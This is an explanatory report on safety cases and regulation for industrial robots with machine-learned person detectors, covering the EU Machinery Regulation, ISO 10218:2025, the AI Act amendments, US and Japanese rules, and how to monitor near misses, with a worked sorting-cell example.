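The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's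 official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service was safe anyway.

Defenders reply that people can be just as biased when they tick off a standard's requirements, and that a written argument at least lets critics see where the reasoning is weak. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which requires writers to record and answer "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false.

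The reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and have enough time. For the sorting cell, the factory could pay an engineer who had no part in the design to write the opposite case, that the arm will injure someone within a year. That engineer would probably think fairly quickly of the arm hitting the worker's head, which a team that had spent months measuring forces on hands might miss.

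### Who owes what

European law treats a robot arm without a specific task as partly completed machinery. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), the arm's maker must assess its risks, declare which requirements it meets and supply assembly instructions. The integrator, who adds the gripper, the boxes and the program, is the manufacturer of the finished machine. The integrator must assess the whole cell, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, then keep the file for at least ten years. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

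In the sorting cell's safety case, the robot maker would supply the evidence that the speed limit works, and the integrator would supply most of the rest. The employer has to keep the cell within its stated limits, train the staff and maintain the safeguards. Much of the evidence about people can come only from the employer, because the other companies have usually left by the time workers get used to the machine.

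A model supplier's duties depend on what it sells. A person detector sold separately to stop machines is a safety component, even if it is only software, so its supplier has a manufacturer's duties. A company that sells a general vision model, which an integrator then turns into a person detector, probably does not have those duties.

Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the supplier of a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide. But amendments from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, exclude machinery from this article, and the European Commission does not have to carry it over into the machinery rules. Integrators therefore need a contract that secures the supplier's test results, notice of changes and access to the approved version.

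Remote updates make it harder to divide responsibility. If a manufacturer plans to send new person detectors to its robots, it remains responsible for them and has to cover the updates in its own assessment. An outside body that certified the old version will normally have to approve any change that could affect safety. A factory or integrator that installs a model the manufacturer did not plan for may be making a "substantial modification", and would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

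However, the definition of a substantial modification is narrow. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. For example, an update that makes a detector worse at finding people who crouch increases the risk, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old model, which doesn't require a new guard. The update might not count as a substantial modification, even though it invalidates the safety case. The manufacturer would still have to correct a machine that no longer met the requirements, and inform the authorities if it endangered people.

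Contracts can close some of this gap by letting the employer postpone a new model until the integrator has checked it. Urgent security fixes should come separately, so that nobody has to accept an untested detector to get one. The maker can also release the update to a few robots first. If people approach each of five robots 20 times an hour, for 16 hours a day, there will be 11,200 approaches in a week. A week without a miss would support a claim of fewer than one miss in about 3,700 approaches. That is enough to catch a badly broken update but far short of the one in 20 million in the earlier example for level d. The robots also need an independent sensor to detect misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

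### What ISO 10218 covers

A company can use ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, to show that it has met many of its duties. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the new edition took nearly eight years. The revision's main aim was to make explicit the requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition had only implied. An integrator can now look up what a safety function must do and how reliable it must be, which leaves less to dispute with the robot maker.

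The standard also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are light, slow and weak enough that they can do little harm, and the requirements for their safety functions are less demanding. All other robots belong to Class II. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test for measuring the greatest force that a Class I robot can exert, so a maker can't just declare that its robot is weak. The arm in the sorting cell, with 20 kilograms of moving parts, would almost certainly be in Class II. A robot's class doesn't settle whether an application is safe, because even a weak robot can injure someone if it is holding a sharp tool such as a knife.

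The new edition requires protection against cyberattacks that could affect safety, such as one that raises the arm's speed limit, but doesn't cover others, such as the theft of production data. It also incorporates the contact limits from ISO's 2016 specification, along with guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand that ISO had published in separate reports. An integrator of a collaborative application (the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot") can now find most of these requirements in one place.

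Machine learning isn't on ANSI's list of the main changes. An integrator can use the standard to decide how reliable a stop has to be, but not how many images of crouching workers a detector's test set should contain. The standard also excludes many of the markets robot makers hope to enter next. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not apply to medical uses, consumer products, or service robots in places open to the public. It covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement. It also excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, so it would offer little help with a robot that hands someone the wrong cleaning fluid.

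| Use or component | Main standards to consult |
|---|---|
| Driverless truck in a factory or warehouse | ISO 3691-4 |
| Self-balancing robot at an industrial site | ISO 25785-1, still a draft |
| Service robot in a home, shop or other public place | ISO 13482 |
| Surgical robot | IEC 60601-1 and IEC 80601-2-77 |
| Rehabilitation robot | IEC 60601-1 and IEC 80601-2-78 |
| Learned component in a safety function | ISO/IEC TR 5469 for guidance, with TS 22440 to follow |

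Which standard applies to a robot depends on how it is used as well as the building it is in. ISO does not count laboratory automation as medical, so a fixed arm that sorts blood samples in a staff-only hospital laboratory can come under ISO 10218. If the hospital put the same arm on wheels and sent it through the wards, the integrator would need other standards for its movement and for contact with patients and visitors.

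### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date. The regulation excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may well cover the cell in Bolzano, but not a copy that a factory bought for production.

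Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires outside assessment for six categories. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the built-in system.

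A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, carries out the assessment. The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. The notified body can examine the design, after which the manufacturer checks its own production against the approved type. The body can instead approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system. Or it can examine each unit, which would make little sense for a detector in 500 identical robots.

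The sorting cell's classifier keeps learning, but it has no safety function as long as a conventional scanner and speed limit protect the worker. The integrator could therefore assess the cell without a notified body. If the software that tracks the worker's body kept learning and also controlled when the arm slowed down, a notified body would have to examine it. Keeping the learned component out of the safety function saves money and makes the safety case easier to support.

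The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the term covers models that learn before delivery and then stay fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a model can count if training enables it to adapt its behaviour. On a narrower reading, only a model that changes during use is self-evolving. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, and the regulation refers elsewhere to a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The Commission's guide could settle this, but IBF Solutions reports that only draft chapters are available and they may still change.

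The disagreement makes less difference for detectors sold separately. Devices that detect people are in a second category, for which manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, the authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements it covers. Without such standards for neural networks, the maker of a learned detector needs a notified body on either reading.

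The disagreement matters much more for detectors that a robot maker builds into its own machine. The second category appears not to cover them, because it lists devices sold separately. On the narrow reading, a maker could therefore sell a humanoid with a frozen built-in person detector after assessing it itself, but could not sell the same network as a separate sensor that way. That difference would be hard to justify, since a person the detector misses is in the same danger either way. Until the Commission settles the question, a cautious maker would go to a notified body.

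The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. The three locked paths in the sorting cell satisfy the rule on task and space quite easily. A robot that accepts any instruction in ordinary language has no such fixed set of movements, so its maker will have to define a much narrower task than the one advertised.

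Some of the requirements concern people's attention and stress, so an assessor can't check them by measuring forces alone. Manufacturers must avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration, which is another reason not to rely on a worker to watch every block. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate what it is about to do, for instance with a light on the box the arm has chosen. Manufacturers must also take account of the psychological stress of working with the machine, and the regulation distinguishes between sharing a space without collaboration and interacting directly.

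### How the AI Act applies to machinery

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. Originally, a machine with a high-risk AI system would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but in 2026 the EU moved machinery to the part of the Act for products that have their own sector rules. It did this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

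Instead, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers should then need only one assessment where they might have needed two. EUROGIP points out that the requirements remain, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

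For about 18 months, the new machinery rules will therefore apply without the additional AI requirements. The rules on self-evolving safety components will apply during this period, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. Manufacturers should measure how often their detectors miss people before the additional requirements take effect in 2028.

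The meaning of "self-evolving" may also affect who has to meet the 2028 requirements. Under the AI Act, a safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires a third party to assess the product. If a frozen built-in detector does not need assessment by a notified body, it would probably be exempt from the additional AI requirements too. The Commission could prevent this by adopting the broader reading in its guide, or by adding built-in detectors to the categories that need outside assessment.

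The amendments also create a way to collect evidence before a product goes on sale. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new article that lets member states permit tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real working conditions. The developer and the authority must agree on a test plan, and the member state must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. For a robot like Digit 5, such tests could show how people move around it in a warehouse. But a country can choose not to allow them, so testing may be much easier in some parts of the EU than in others.

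### The United States and Japan

The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The standard is voluntary, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no regulation specifically for robots. OSHA relies on general rules about guarding machines and isolating them from power during maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. After an accident, OSHA can use the standard as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and had a practical remedy.

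American law has no general equivalent of the EU's compulsory assessment for self-evolving safety components in machinery. A robot maker can hire a certifier, and a large customer may insist on it, but much of the legal pressure comes after installation, through inspections of the employer and lawsuits against suppliers. This lets companies introduce new detectors sooner, but a small employer may be responsible for judging a system without access to the necessary data.

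Japan also places the main duty on employers, but its rules for robots are more specific. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a fence or an equivalent measure wherever contact with an industrial robot could endanger workers. In 2013 the labour ministry clarified that employers may omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that contact would not endanger anyone, or if the robot meets the requirements of ISO 10218.

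The ordinance doesn't count machines as industrial robots if none of their drive motors is rated above 80 watts. A low rating is easy to check but poor evidence that contact is harmless. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80-watt motor moving an arm at 0.25 metres per second could in principle push with 320 newtons, more than twice the limit for clamping a hand.

If the same cell used a person detector that kept learning, its maker would need a notified body in the EU, while companies in the United States and Japan could rely largely on their own risk assessments. A company that sells in all three markets could use one safety case, since the forces and stopping distances are the same everywhere, but it would need different supporting documents for each.

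### After installation

The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to keep records of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and software that performs a safety function, it must also be able to record data on that software's safety decisions and keep that data for one year. Both kinds of record exist only to show the authorities that the machine meets the requirements, so a factory that wants to learn from its own near misses should probably set up a separate log.

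For the sorting cell, that log could record the classifier's version, the lamps' state, the arm's speed, the distance to the nearest person, and the reason for every slowdown. Distances and speeds are usually more useful than video, and they intrude less on workers' privacy. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running, so the employer can check each morning whether someone changed it overnight.

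The factory should count the following as near misses, even if nobody is hurt:

- any unplanned contact between the arm and a person, however light
- any movement above 0.25 metres per second with someone inside the protective distance
- any movement to a wrong box while a hand is within reach of the arm
- any restart while someone is in an area that should be empty
- any safeguard that staff have bypassed

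The count should be a rate, such as near misses per 1,000 hours of shared work, because busy months will have more of them. Suppose a cell with steady hours averages four a month. If the events are independent, chance alone will produce nine or more in about 2 per cent of months, so an alarm set at nine would go off without a real change about once every four years. That seems acceptable. A single serious event, such as a restart with someone inside, should trigger an investigation whatever the average is.

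The number of reported close approaches may fall because workers have stopped reporting them. The employer can check this by comparing the reports with the automatic log. If the reports have stopped but the log contains as many close approaches as before, workers have probably got used to them or begun to fear blame.

The safety case also needs a list of changes that reopen it. For the sorting cell, it might look like this:

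| Change | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| A heavier block or a new gripper | Contact, and distance if the arm takes longer to brake |
| A fourth box, or a box in a new place | Distance, contact, learning and people |
| New software in the safety controller | Distance, contact, detection and learning |
| A night shift or temporary staff | People |
| A new version of the classifier, with the same locked paths | None about injury, but the factory should check the sorting |
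| A near miss that the case had ruled out | The claim it contradicts, and any other claim with the same assumption |

The classifier changes far more often than anything else in the table, but because of the locked paths and the conventional speed limit, the claims about injury don't have to be reassessed each time. If the factory replaces the scanner with the learned tracking software, perhaps to avoid needless slowdowns, the claim about detection will no longer be true. The assessor will then have to show how often the software misses a person, and in the EU a notified body may have to examine it before the cell can run again.
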